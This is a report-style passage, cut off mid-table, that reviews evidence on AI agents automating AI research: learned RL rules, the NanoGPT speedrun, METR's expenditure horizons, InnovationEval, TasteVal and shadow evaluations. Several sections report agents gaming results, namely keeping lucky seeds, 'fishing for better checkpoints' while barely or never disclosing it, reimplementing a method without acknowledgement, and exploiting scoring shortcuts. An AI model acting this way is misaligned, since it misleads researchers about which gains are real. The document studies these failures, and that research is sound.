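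Disco57 outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on Atari. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, was 13.86 on a scale where a human player scores about 1, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary. DeepMind also tested the rule on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of unfamiliar games, and on the games Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Lehman (2025), in a commentary for *Nature*, reported that the rule beat human-designed ones on several unfamiliar tasks. A second search, using more varied environments, produced a stronger rule, Disco103.

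This is the clearest case of a search on a fixed score finding a learning method that works elsewhere. But the rule carried over from some games to others, all of which have quick and unambiguous scores. It may not help a language model learn bookkeeping. DeepMind's researchers also chose the games and designed the meta-network, so the search only had to find the rule.

Variety in the training games seems to matter. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) found that rules like the 2020 one still did worse in unfamiliar environments, and that how much worse depended on the choice of training environments. Its method kept generating simple grid worlds that exposed weaknesses in the current rule. The resulting rule did much better on Atari than the 2020 rule, although the search had used only grid worlds.

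The number of steps these searches need is another constraint. *GREMLIN* (2026), which searches for rules on randomly generated games, estimates that Disco57 needed about 34.2 billion steps of play. *GREMLIN* used 224.8 million, about 150 times fewer, by training small agents that read a short list of numbers instead of images. Billions of steps are feasible in game simulators but not in a real sales department or chemistry laboratory.

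### Searching across many research problems

An agent that writes code can change more than an update rule. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, a program that generates research problems for such agents. The agent develops an algorithm on some datasets, and DiscoGen tests the algorithm on others the agent has not seen. For example, the agent might design a way of scoring an image classifier's errors while working with the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10. DiscoGen would then use that scoring method to train a classifier on a third collection, CIFAR-100.

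Many earlier benchmarks tested an algorithm on the same datasets the agent had used to develop it, so researchers couldn't tell a general method from one fitted to those datasets. DiscoGen can generate about 99 billion problems in 14 fields of machine learning, but 98 per cent come from one field, multi-agent reinforcement learning, so they are less varied than the total suggests.

Goldie and colleagues tested three open models, and none beat the standard algorithms overall. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced working code in about 66 per cent of attempts. Based on its rating, the standard algorithms would be expected to win 64 per cent of comparisons against it on the development datasets and 70 per cent on the hidden ones. Two of the three models fell further behind on the hidden datasets, which suggests that they had fitted their algorithms to the development data. Some failures were very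 simple, such as code that assumed the dimensions of a particular dataset.

In a second experiment, Goldie and colleagues tried to make the agent better at research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote DeepSeek's instructions 30 times based on the agent's results, using either one problem or up to 30 different ones. On hidden datasets from the fields used for tuning, the agent's rating was 965 after tuning on one problem and 1,067 after tuning on 30. In new fields the ratings were 983 and 1,024, but the 95 per cent intervals overlap. Instructions tuned on many problems contained more general research advice, while those tuned on few focused on those problems' details.

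The result suggests that practising on varied research problems can make an agent better at new ones. But the experiment changed only a prompt, and the agent developed each algorithm for one field at a time. The result doesn't show that training a model's weights on such problems would make the model explore unfamiliar tasks more efficiently.

### Tuning runs and the NanoGPT speedrun

Karpathy's tuning run is a simpler kind of search. After months of adjusting a small language model by hand, he gave the job to an agent. It used one chip, with about five minutes for each training run, and tried to reduce the model's prediction error at the end of the run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes over about two days and found the 20 that Karpathy later applied to a larger model. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans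 are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes a single night, but 700 five-minute runs on one chip would take about 58 hours.

Most of the successful changes were small adjustments, for example to the constants of the optimiser, the software that turns errors into weight changes. The agent also changed the random seed, which determines the model's starting weights. A lucky seed improves the result of that run but doesn't help the next model. Karpathy concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the process wherever an objective metric exists, though he doubts that AI's gains will carry over smoothly to areas he calls "softer".

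The NanoGPT speedrun provides a long record of human work for comparison. In this public contest, volunteers train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed prediction error as fast as they can, using the same web text and eight chips of the same type. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up.

In April 2026 METR classified the first 77 records by the origin of their ideas. Techniques imported from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest made it a further 1.6 times faster. One of those inventions, the optimiser Muon, cut training time by 21 per cent, and developers later used it for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. So a contest with a narrow score has produced a method that helps to train much larger models,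 although people rather than AI systems invented it.

METR (2026) has since measured what agents can add by themselves. It defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value only below that budget. Interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model suggested that people needed about 16 hours for each 1 per cent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

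METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve record 78. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that survived repeated testing. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best were Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5 per cent faster, and GPT-5.5, at about 1 per cent. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 of labour into the contest.

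The exact horizons depend heavily on how much it costs people to make a 1 per cent improvement. If it costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon is $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon is $14,400. The estimate of $2,500 may be too low because it leaves out general thinking and conversation, on which one contributor spent around 500 hours in a year.

The agents' changes differed in how useful they would be elsewhere. GPT-5.5 rewrote the software that loads the training text, a change the contest's maintainer called the "coolest". Opus 4.8 rearranged the training schedule and needed about 4 per cent fewer steps. Both models also proposed shortcuts tied to the exact target, such as ending the run the first time the error reached it. The maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the ideas but described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs".

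METR had first started the agents from a much older record, but some reused improvements they had probably seen in their training data. One wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR discarded those runs. When it asked the models about records after number 78, none showed any knowledge of them.

Even a large improvement in this contest might have little to do with learning efficiency, because the contest is scored on time. Suppose one method reaches the target in 100 seconds using 500 million tokens of text, and another takes 90 seconds but uses 700 million. The second method would win despite needing more data. Karpathy's agent also worked against a time limit, and Anthropic's test of training code likewise measures speed. To improve learning efficiency directly, an agent would need to be scored under a limit on data.

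### Why agents may stall

Cunningham and Shetty offer an explanation for why agents can beat people at first and then fall behind. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples. A robot picks faster but can reach only a share λ of them, near the bottom. Suppose a company spends *h* on people and *a* on agents, who find the remaining apples within their reach at rates *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ. The share of apples left on the tree is then

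λ exp(−*r*ₕ*h* − *r*ₐ*a*) + (1 − λ) exp(−*r*ₕ*h*).

The two terms represent the low apples, which both AI and people can pick, and the high apples, which only people can pick. The table uses the invented values λ = 0.3, *r*ₐ = 1 and *r*ₕ = 0.1.

| Units spent | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 28.5% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 29.5% | 33.0% |
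| 10 | 30.0% | 63.2% |

People overtake the agents at about 3.4 units of spending, which is the expenditure horizon in this example. A company using both should switch to people even earlier, after 1.35 units, because from then on the next unit produces more if spent on people than on agents. Running the same agent again would add almost nothing, since it would reach for the same apples. A new model with a longer reach would bring another burst of progress.

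Cunningham and Shetty extend the model to agents whose discoveries improve the next generation of agents. Here *f* is the number of apples in each extra centimetre of height, and β is the number of centimetres each apple adds to the next robot's reach. Progress sustains itself without human help if *f*β is above 1. If an extra centimetre of reach uncovers 20 apples and each adds 0.04 centimetres, the next gain in reach is 0.8 centimetres, so the gains die away. With 30 apples, the next gain is 1.2 centimetres, so the gains grow.

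This version gives every apple the same effect on reach, which is a serious simplification for studying spillover. A faster data loader and a method that learns from a tenth of the examples each count as one apple, but the learning method could extend the reach of every later model. This version also ignores that a human discovery could create new low apples. For example, when somebody invents an optimiser, an agent can tune its settings.

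A study by researchers from Tsinghua University and elsewhere, described by Turing Post, shows a similar pattern. Agents had to improve other language models through further training. Across 5,111 training runs, they raised average benchmark scores from 10.4 to 23.0 per cent. They usually chose a strategy at the start and then adjusted its details, trying a different strategy in only about 2 per cent of cases. Memory and feedback raised their scores further but didn't make them reconsider the strategy. Giving the agents themselves two to eight times as much computing power hardly helped on the hardest tasks.

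Agents are becoming more capable, however. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier quickly. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't add new ideas to the leading entry, so they started from an older one and mostly shortened its training schedule. Fable, a newer Claude model, made several new changes to the leading entry and set a record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR's study didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so its results probably understate what agents can now do.

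### An attempt to rediscover a self-teaching method

The speedrun mostly tests whether agents can make training faster. In InnovationEval, Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new way for a model to learn. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, comparing the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique human researchers had recently published in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access, and their underlying models had never seen the SDPO paper.

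Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time to beat a strong existing method. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved a small one, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Measured generously, its gain was 35 per cent of SDPO's, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times, and without the gains that Owen and Bye ruled out of scope, its gain was only 15 per cent of SDPO's.

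Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the repeats only briefly in its final report, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. An agent that does this can raise its score for weeks without learning anything about the method, and people then have to spend time finding out which gains are real.

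Newer models didn't fully match SDPO either, although their training data had probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly reimplementing SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Even when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, the model fell short of the original result. So the agents had trouble making the idea work even when they had it.

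This is the most direct test so far of whether a research agent can find a better learning method, but it covers only one method. The target was also demanding, because SDPO is a published human success. Most human attempts to invent a training technique presumably fail, and a fair comparison would need a group of human researchers with the same time, chips and starting code. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI R&D, but they also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

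### Better algorithms or better data

The value of searching for methods depends partly on where past progress came from. If Reed is right that it came mostly from data, an agent that searches only for algorithms leaves out the larger source of progress.

The speedrun is evidence that algorithms and software matter a great deal. Contestants all train on the same collection of text, so the 33-fold speed-up can't have come from better data. But the contest also scores models on predicting that same kind of text. Better data may have contributed far more to the skills users want, such as giving legal advice or using a spreadsheet, and the contest wouldn't show it.

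Even when the data doesn't change, much of what people call algorithmic progress consists of doing the same calculations faster. METR cites Parker Whitfill's estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2 on the same hardware fell 707-fold. Hans Gundlach estimates that the cost fell about 75-fold. These totals measure different things, but Whitfill and Gundlach both found that the number of calculations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to between 27 and 41 over seven years. If that rate held throughout, the remaining factor of roughly 17 to 26 in Whitfill's figure came from running calculations faster. Faster calculation frees money for other experiments, but it doesn't make a model learn more from each example.

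A search on small models could easily overlook a method whose advantage appears only at a thousand times the size, or choose one whose advantage disappears at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as models grow. These included the Transformer and the Chinchilla result, which showed how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text.

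Researchers could measure the contributions of data and algorithms by training models with every combination of old and new data and algorithms. Suppose that reaching a certain skill takes 100 units of compute with the old algorithm and old data, 50 with only the new algorithm, and 20 with only the new data. If it takes 10 units with both, the algorithm contributes a factor of 2 and the data a factor of 5. If it takes 4 units, the new algorithm helps more on the new data than on the old, and there is no unique way to divide the credit. These factors could also change with the skill and the size of the model.

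The dispute matters somewhat less if agents can improve data as well as algorithms. In the study that Turing Post describes, the agents prepared the training data themselves. SDPO is an algorithm that also supplies data, because it turns the model's failed attempts into material to learn from. Neither approach supplies the outside data that Reed thinks broad capability requires.

### When a search would find general learning

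A search is most likely to find a general learning method if it rewards rapid improvement on tasks it hasn't used before. DeepMind tested its learning rule this way. The speedrun mainly lacks such tasks, since its text and target never change. The tasks also have to vary in the ways that matter, as Reed's objection implies. Researchers could delay or corrupt the feedback in some of the games, which would at least remove methods that rely on immediate feedback.

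The final test has to stay hidden from the search, and the researchers can't use it too often. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants in the speedrun. Suppose 650 variants had no real effect and luck varied their scores with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best would still look about 3.1 points better than average. Running every variant eight times and averaging the scores would reduce this false gain to about 1.1 points, and testing only the winner on new tasks would show no gain on average. But if the agent could see those new results and try again, it would soon fit its method to them too.

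A method should also work at several model sizes before anyone expects it to improve frontier models. Muon passed this test, but many small adjustments probably wouldn't. METR notes that researchers may have to spend millions of dollars on computing power to learn whether a change to a frontier model's initial training works. A company that can afford only a few large tests needs good judgement about which discoveries to try.

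Finally, the search must be able to change how the model learns. An agent that can adjust only the training schedule won't discover continual learning, however good its score is. Current agents seldom change strategy on their own, so people may have to specify what the agents can change and how to measure it. The agents would still have to search competently and report failures honestly, and InnovationEval found problems with both.

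## Tests of research judgement against human researchers

Better judgement would help agents with these searches, because a researcher with good taste drops weak ideas early and doesn't mistake a lucky run for progress. Several groups have compared the judgement of AI systems with that of human researchers. In the simplest tests, a model picks the better of two proposals. In the most open ones, agents spend days on an unanswered question. AI systems have done best on tests between these extremes, where they could run experiments and see a score after each one.

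### Ranking papers and proposals

In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure "strategic taste", which is close to what this report calls vision. They collected 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and ranked them by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months. A model read short summaries of the papers' main ideas, two at a time, and chose between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the citation ranking poorly, and weaker open models did about as well. Longer summaries hardly improved the predictions.

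This is weak evidence that the models lacked vision. Nobody gave the same summaries to human researchers, who might have failed too. Every paper had at least 20 citations, so the models had to separate successful papers from very successful ones. Citations also depend on fashion and the authors' fame. Mahajan and colleagues call citation speed a flawed measure and conclude only that leading models are not superhuman at the task.

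*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used the opinions of experienced researchers as the standard. The researchers scored proposals for AI safety experiments, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only judgements in which they felt strongly confident, and has 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would score 77 per cent. With so few pairs, luck could move a score by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5's score is hard to distinguish from guessing but does seem worse than an expert's.

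A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers and Fable 5 both had too little to work with. He estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web.

A model that disagrees with experts may also be right. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided this problem by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments that had already been run as part of TasteVal. The models read the task, the proposed experiment, and the earlier experiments with their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change in score between one experiment and the next. Always repeating the previous score would give an average error of 0.61, and random variation in training and scoring prevents any predictor from getting below about 0.21. The best models closed half of the gap between these two errors.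 This skill saves compute, since a researcher who can predict a result can skip the experiment. They report no human predictions for comparison.

### The next step in an investigation

Anthropic's next-step test isolates a single decision in the middle of a project. It draws on sessions from early 2026 in which Anthropic researchers worked with Claude on questions such as why a training run kept crashing. A model received the work up to the point where the researcher took a detour, and proposed the next step. A separate Claude model, which could read how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better. The win rates mentioned earlier were 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

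A win rate above half doesn't show that a model has better judgement than the researcher, because Anthropic chose the 129 moments knowing that the researcher could have done better. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose a good next step 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the test includes only moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will win 80 per cent of them despite having equal judgement. The actual moments were probably difficult for everyone, so a model with equal judgement would win less than 80 per cent of them. Anthropic warns that this is not a like-for-like comparison with people. It uses the researcher's choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models, which is reasonable because every model faced the same moments.

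The moments at which the researcher had chosen well, where the models won only about 20 per cent of the time, have the opposite bias. Together the two win rates allow a rough calculation. If a share *q* of all decisions are detours and the rest are good choices, the model wins

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

of the time. This is above one half only if *q* is more than 68 per cent. If one decision in ten is a detour, the model wins about 24 per cent. The calculation is crude, since many decisions are neither detours nor clearly good, but it suggests that Mythos Preview would have been more useful as an adviser to a researcher who was stuck than as a replacement for her.

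Using a Claude model as the judge adds some uncertainty because it might prefer suggestions that resemble its own, although the 20 per cent result shows that it doesn't simply favour Claude. The judge also had evidence of what followed from the researcher's step but had to predict what would have followed from the model's step, which nobody carried out.

### Experimental taste under a fixed budget

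In TasteVal, by contrast, somebody carries out the model's suggestions. It tests whether a model can choose a series of experiments and learn from their results. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks on subjects such as choosing training data, fine-tuning models and protecting them against hostile prompts. They keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one they had decided not to use.

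In that task, the researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The pool is raw web text, full of menus, spam and machine translation, with about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's prediction error, averaged over the languages with equal weight. The researcher therefore has to decide how strictly to filter the text and how many times to repeat the scarce Zulu text.

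The model under test describes each experiment in words, and the fixed coding agent, Opus 4.8, runs it on a single chip and returns the measurements without advice. Human experts used the same coding agent, so a model can't win by writing better code. The agent wasn't told whether a request came from a person or a model. One automatic monitor rejects requests so vague that the agent would have to make research decisions, and another checks the agent's reports for opinions. The arrangement doesn't seem to hold models back, because Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it designed and coded the experiments itself.

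Each attempt had 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They didn't let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each model made six attempts at each task, and the best human attempt on that task was the baseline.

The *compute multiplier* is the ratio described earlier, so a model that reaches the expert's score with half the experimental compute has a multiplier of 2. Two attempts rarely finish level, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. Suppose the expert finishes at 70 points after 40 hours and the model at 60. If the expert had passed 60 after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers geometrically, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. (To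 place very weak and very strong models on the same scale, they compare them with a model nearer their own level and convert the result.)

Jaffe and Sherburn also report final performance on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's final result scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
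| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best human attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 5 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, needed less than half the experts' compute. The 95 per cent interval for its multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differ enormously between tasks and there are only eight of them, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to do. The comparison is fairly strict because it sets the model's average attempt against the best of several human attempts. Including salaries and chips, a human attempt cost $9,123 on average and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282.

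### Two trends from the same runs

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Final performance has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change of pace.

Diminishing returns probably explain part of the difference. Gains from experiments usually come quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose an expert reaches a performance of 0.5 after 2 hours, 0.8 after 10 and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.5 has a multiplier of 2/40, or 0.05. One that finishes at 0.8 has a multiplier of 0.25, and one that finishes at 1.0 has a multiplier of 1.

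Raising performance from 0.5 to 0.8, a 60 per cent gain, increases the compute multiplier fivefold, and raising it from 0.8 to 1.0, a gain of only 25 per cent, increases it another fourfold. Steady growth in final performance can therefore look like an acceleration in the compute multiplier as models approach the expert's level. The measured results fit this pattern. Opus 5.5's final performance was 13 per cent higher than Opus 4.8's, but its multiplier was 2.7 times as large.

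The faster trend still reflects a real gain, since a company short of chips benefits if it reaches the same result in half the time. But the 3-month doubling doesn't mean that the quality of research doubles every three months. Progress in final performance may also have accelerated somewhat. The most likely date for a change of pace is again December 2025, but there are too few data to confirm a change (*p* = 0.12).

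Forecasts are sensitive to which of the two trends is used. When Jaffe and Sherburn used the faster one in the AI Futures model, the share of simulations in which taste alone sustains an acceleration rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They had to assume that the choice of problems, which they didn't measure, improves just as fast.

Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training models for experimental taste directly. If so, taste improved as a by-product of general progress. Spillover from narrow training could explain this, but taste and narrow skills could also have improved together without one causing the other. Outsiders also can't check what the companies trained their models on.

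Extra thinking also raised Opus 5's multiplier, from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest. In another version, Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep thinking between experiments, and it often wrote down predictions and decided in advance what result would make it stop an experiment. Its multiplier appeared to rise by a further 38 per cent, although the interval includes no gain. More thinking can therefore replace some experiments, at least when the model can soon check its guesses against a score.

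The models won, but they were not better at every part of the job. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea halfway, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

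### Agents with a score to raise

Anthropic's agents for weak-to-strong supervision had more freedom, since they wrote their own code and worked in parallel. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how the agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap, compared with 23 per cent for two people.

The problem was to train a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a much weaker 0.5-billion-parameter model. The weak model predicted which of two chat answers people would prefer, and was often wrong. Suppose the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the stronger model would reach 80 per cent if trained on correct labels. A training method that gets the stronger model to 70 per cent using the weak model's labels recovers half the gap.

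Nine agents running Opus 4.6 worked for five days, shared their findings in a forum and could have their methods scored an unlimited number of times. The human figure comes from two of the study's authors, who spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. It fairly measures what that tuning achieved, but nobody knows how well a larger human team would have done by inventing new methods with the same compute and unlimited scoring.

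The agents succeeded in several directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. When trials are quick and easy to run, researchers who rule out ideas by instinct can miss some that work. But people had given each agent a different direction to start from. When the agents chose for themselves, they soon settled on a few familiar approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. People therefore supplied part of the judgement behind the 97 per cent result by deciding how to spread effort over different ideas.

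The agents' best method also worked on maths and code without changes to its design. Another worked on maths but failed on code, where it relied on guesses that the stronger model couldn't make well. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production software. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been luck. They suspect that they drew too little information out of the base model, so a better implementation might do more.

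Wen and colleagues ran the main search only on chat preferences, because the agents had found shortcuts on the other tasks. On maths, for example, an agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it could score well without solving the supervision problem. Agents also kept random seeds that happened to score well, as they did in InnovationEval.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) later repeated the approach on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. Agents running Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduced each behaviour without harming general ability. In all ten cases, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For seven of the behaviours, 28 experienced researchers submitted 30 ideas after up to eight hours of work each. On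 average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours.

The comparison was uneven because the researchers had one attempt each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its result, while the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each behaviour. Chen and colleagues think the results support a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

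Starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results, although assigned directions had helped in the earlier study. The nine agents in that study each received a different direction, whereas each run here began from a single idea, so the earlier benefit probably came more from variety than from human insight into which direction was best.

### Open questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents' research judgement when they have no score to guide them. In its *shadow evaluations*, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and writes its own paper. The original authors then grade the agent's paper as if they were reviewing for a conference. Because the original paper is unpublished, the agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewers know the question well because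 they have spent months on it.

The test used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One studied the structure of language models' personas and how to control them. The other looked for a way to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, differs from its training data. Agents running Opus 4.8 had five days, later extended to six, along with $3,000 for model use, money for chips and full access to the web.

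The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 points out of 6 and the other 1. The agents searched the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one fault in the software around the model, so engineering wasn't the cause of the rejections. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors. The reviewers also found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

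The agents made mistakes when those hypotheses ran into problems. The TabPFN agent tested six approaches on small datasets with artificial changes and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then spent most of the remaining 110 hours supporting the claim that no such method could work. One reviewer called this inference "a huge leap". The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when a quick test gave mildly positive results.

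Both agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in its 15 or so reviews and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but addressing the criticism required new data or a new design. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit.

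The agents reported their failures, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden results or invented better ones in the final papers.

If AI reviewers can recognise poor research, developers could use their verdicts as a training reward, and agents might improve quickly. Kirgis and colleagues point out that these runs can't show whether the reviewers have this ability. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

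Two papers are a very small sample, and the study has other weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. They had also worked for months, while the agents had six days, and nobody tested what a human researcher would produce in that time. The agents had to hand in a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed one of them towards its negative result. These problems make it hard to say how far the agents were behind people, but they seem less likely to explain the rejections, since the papers' faults included test data the agents had hand-picked and conclusions that didn't follow.

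Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team have publicly taken the position that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. To limit the effect of this view on the study, they recruited co-authors with other views and collected 12 collaborators' predictions before sharing any results. The median prediction was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. They also published the reviews and most of the logs. The co-authors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had committed to a conclusion too early. Kapoor and Narayanan, both core team members, write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they would like to work with people who hold opposing views in future evaluations.

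One reader of that essay argued that budgeting time and deciding when to stop exploring may depend as much on the software around the model as on the model itself. Kirgis and colleagues had partly tested this by giving the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol found a suitable real dataset, whereas Opus 4.8 had mostly worked without one. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mainly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. It also ended with a negative result and no new contribution.

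### How expert taste and rejected papers can both occur

The two sets of results come partly from different models. In TasteVal, Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, has a compute multiplier of 0.84, and GPT-5.6 Sol has 0.59. No one has published a shadow evaluation of Opus 5.5. But Opus 4.8 matched the best experts' final performance in TasteVal, so its age can't fully explain why the two sets of results differ.

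The score in TasteVal makes a large difference because a bad choice of experiment soon leads to a poor result, measured on data much like that of the final test. On an open question, an agent has to decide which measurement would count as an answer, and then whether a poor result means that the idea is wrong or that the test was too weak.

Small errors of judgement then accumulate. Suppose a project needs 20 decisions. An agent that gets each one right 95 per cent of the time will get all 20 right in only 36 per cent of projects. If it can use a score to notice and repair four out of five mistakes, that figure rises to 82 per cent. An agent that looks like an expert on scored projects could therefore fail at most projects that have no score.

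Jaffe and Sherburn tried something similar by hiding the scoring rule, the validation data and all scores on four of their tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The lower multipliers also understate how well the models compare with the human experts, who had seen their scores. The models built their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden data would be, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score badly.

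TasteVal's rules also prevent one of the failures in the shadow evaluations, where agents could declare an early result final and stop. TasteVal requires each researcher to use all 40 hours of chip time.

Finally, TasteVal doesn't demand much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72 per cent combined known techniques, 20 per cent tuned an existing recipe and 8 per cent changed a technique's structure. With forty hours on one chip, people and models seem to do well by choosing well among known ideas. Much of AI R&D requires this skill, so it is valuable, but conference reviewers also want a new contribution.

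The difference suggests that AI systems could already help people find better learning methods once someone has defined a score that measures the goal well. The shadow evaluations give much less reason to expect the same systems to notice when they are using the wrong score.

### Who chose the problem

In nearly all of these tests, people chose the problem in advance. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks, Anthropic's researchers chose weak-to-strong supervision and the ten bad behaviours, and researchers with unpublished papers wrote the questions for the shadow evaluations. In the next-step test, the researcher had decided what to investigate before the session began. The tests therefore provide evidence about taste but almost none about vision. TastyBench and *TASTE* are the partial exceptions, because the importance of a problem can affect the ranking, but the models only compared ideas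 that people had already had.

Vision is hard to test against the past. Researchers could take a model whose training data ends in 2023, ask it which problems deserve several years of work, and compare its answers with what later mattered. But if the model chose a direction that everyone had ignored, nobody could tell whether that direction was a mistake or a missed opportunity.

Researchers could run a forward test by funding some problems chosen by people and some chosen by AI, giving both groups the same staff and compute, and waiting to see which succeed. The test would need many projects, because most research directions fail regardless of who chooses them. If 5 per cent of the human choices and 10 per cent of the AI choices eventually succeeded, the researchers would need about 430 projects in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

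## Whether narrow and broad scores rise together across models

A forward test of vision would take years, but public benchmark scores already exist for well over a hundred models. Models that score well on coding and mathematics tend to be good at other things too, though it is harder to say why.

### One factor behind many scores

Suppose four models, each released a year after the last, take three tests. The scores are invented.

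| Model | Maths | Code | Office work | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
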